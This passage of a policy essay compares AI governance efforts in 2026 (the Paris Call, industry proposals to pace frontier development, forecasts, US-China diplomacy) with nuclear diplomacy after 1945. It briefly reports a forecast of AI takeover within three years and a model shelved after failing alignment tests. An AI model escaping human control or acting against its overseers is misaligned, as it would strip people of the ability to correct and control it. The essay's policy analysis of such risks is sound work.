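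Participants in Bridgetown also wanted access to AI technology, which a treaty to restrain AI might not give them. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, and participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports. A treaty can combine access with restraint, as the NPT did by offering peaceful nuclear technology in return for restraint. But someone would have to supply the chips, and the countries with the most were not the ones asking for a framework.

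France has tried to lead without the United States or China. The Paris Call's signers include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google or Meta. In Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signers describe rapid results on incident reporting and verification as urgent, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk and promise outside testing only "where appropriate". The French group CeSIA said the agreement lacked teeth, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). It could still produce useful standards, and Britain wants to take AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). In early December, eight European groups met in Paris and agreed to work together to "win the AI race", in the words of Euronews' *Eight European groups agree in Paris to collaborate* (2026).

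In 1946 the United States led the negotiations, if half-heartedly, and offered to give up its monopoly on the atomic bomb under certain conditions. In 2026, the governments that most want a general agreement control little frontier AI, and the government that controls the most has ruled out global rules.

### Organized experts

On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI builds better AI. About thirty scientists went to Washington to lobby in late 1945, so by numbers alone the AI workers are well organized.

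Their employers have since gone further. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined a law for frontier laboratories that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. At the Security Council, he had suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

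On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. They proposed measuring these limits by perplexity and requiring a company to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web.

Axios reported that David Sacks, who advises Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has bent regulation to serve its own interests. The charge deserves some weight, because large companies can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than small ones, and a rule that makes everybody wait would help whoever is ahead. Brockman adds to the suspicion because he has also backed Leading the Future, the political committee that argues AI rules would help China.

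But the power to block training would first affect the companies with the largest models, including Amodei's own. OpenAI has also held back a model without any law requiring it to. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved the model after it fell short in alignment tests, according to Reuters. A better-aligned successor came out in November, so the setback was modest. The executives may well believe what they say and also prefer the version that suits their business.

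The atomic scientists were in a simpler position than AI executives. They had finished building the bomb, earned nothing from selling more, and were heroes to the public because it had helped end a war. AI executives are asking for restraint while they train stronger models and compete for customers. Their employees' position is closer to that of the scientists, though many depend on these companies for their salaries and shares. Academic critics such as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, are in the position most like the atomic scientists', but they have less access to the newest models.

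Experts on AI are also more divided about what to do than the atomic scientists were. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead at full speed. The atomic scientists disagreed about many things too, but no large industry was paying some of them to build more weapons.

Companies also face a legal obstacle. On September 18, six days after Amodei called for a slowdown, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders illegally colluded by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. Anthropic had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Whatever the court decides, the suit gives companies a reason to want governments to set the pace of development. But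 that same month, Trump brought AI executives together to sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation.

Experts helped bring AI before the Security Council, which is more than Bohr achieved in 1944. They have had less effect on the White House, whereas the atomic scientists found officials willing to use their ideas.

### What could close the window

A decisive lead would remove the leader's main reason to share control. American officials may think they already have one, since Bessent believes China is probably many years behind in making its own chips. But the best Chinese models are only months behind in capability. Washington could therefore overestimate its lead by judging its rival on one input, as Groves did in 1945. Faster progress by the leader could also make the lead decisive. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI said an avalanche of advances in pretraining was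 conceivable as soon as 2027.

Wide diffusion would close the window more gradually. If algorithms improve at the rate of the central estimate, matching today's models will take a thousandth as much compute by late 2030. An agreement signed after that could still cover newer and stronger systems, but it would come too late to keep today's capabilities in a few hands.

Military use of AI may become entrenched before diplomats agree on rules. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone programs and aims for it to begin operating by October 1, 2027, according to a November 30 internal memo reported by DefenseScoop. The experts working on the Geneva rules have until about November 2028 to produce a text. By then the command could have been operating for more than a year, with budgets and careers that depend on it. Commercial dependence grows in a similar way, though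 a treaty that limited only new training runs would let companies keep using existing models.

Forecasters disagree widely about how much time remains. In November 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". If he is right, an agreement has to be working before the end of 2029. The Forecasting Research Institute got much later dates in April and May for a different milestone, AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) in 2047.

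The panel and Christiano differ partly because they addressed different questions. An AI could be dangerous long before it outperformed the best lawyers, the best accountants and everyone else. The panel also answered before the rapid progress of the summer and autumn. Christiano gave no exact probability, so the accuracy of his warning is hard to judge. But a government that trusted the panel would see little reason to hurry, while one that trusted Christiano would act before Guterres's successor took office.

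The political calendar is easier to predict than the technology. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and their trade truce runs until January 10, 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) think the new chip restrictions and the unfinished tariff deal could strain the relationship. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so any opening that depends on these two men can last about two years at most. If the opening began with the events of September 2026 and lasts about a year, like earlier ones that depended on a crisis and a few leaders, it will close before the framework Guterres asked for is due.
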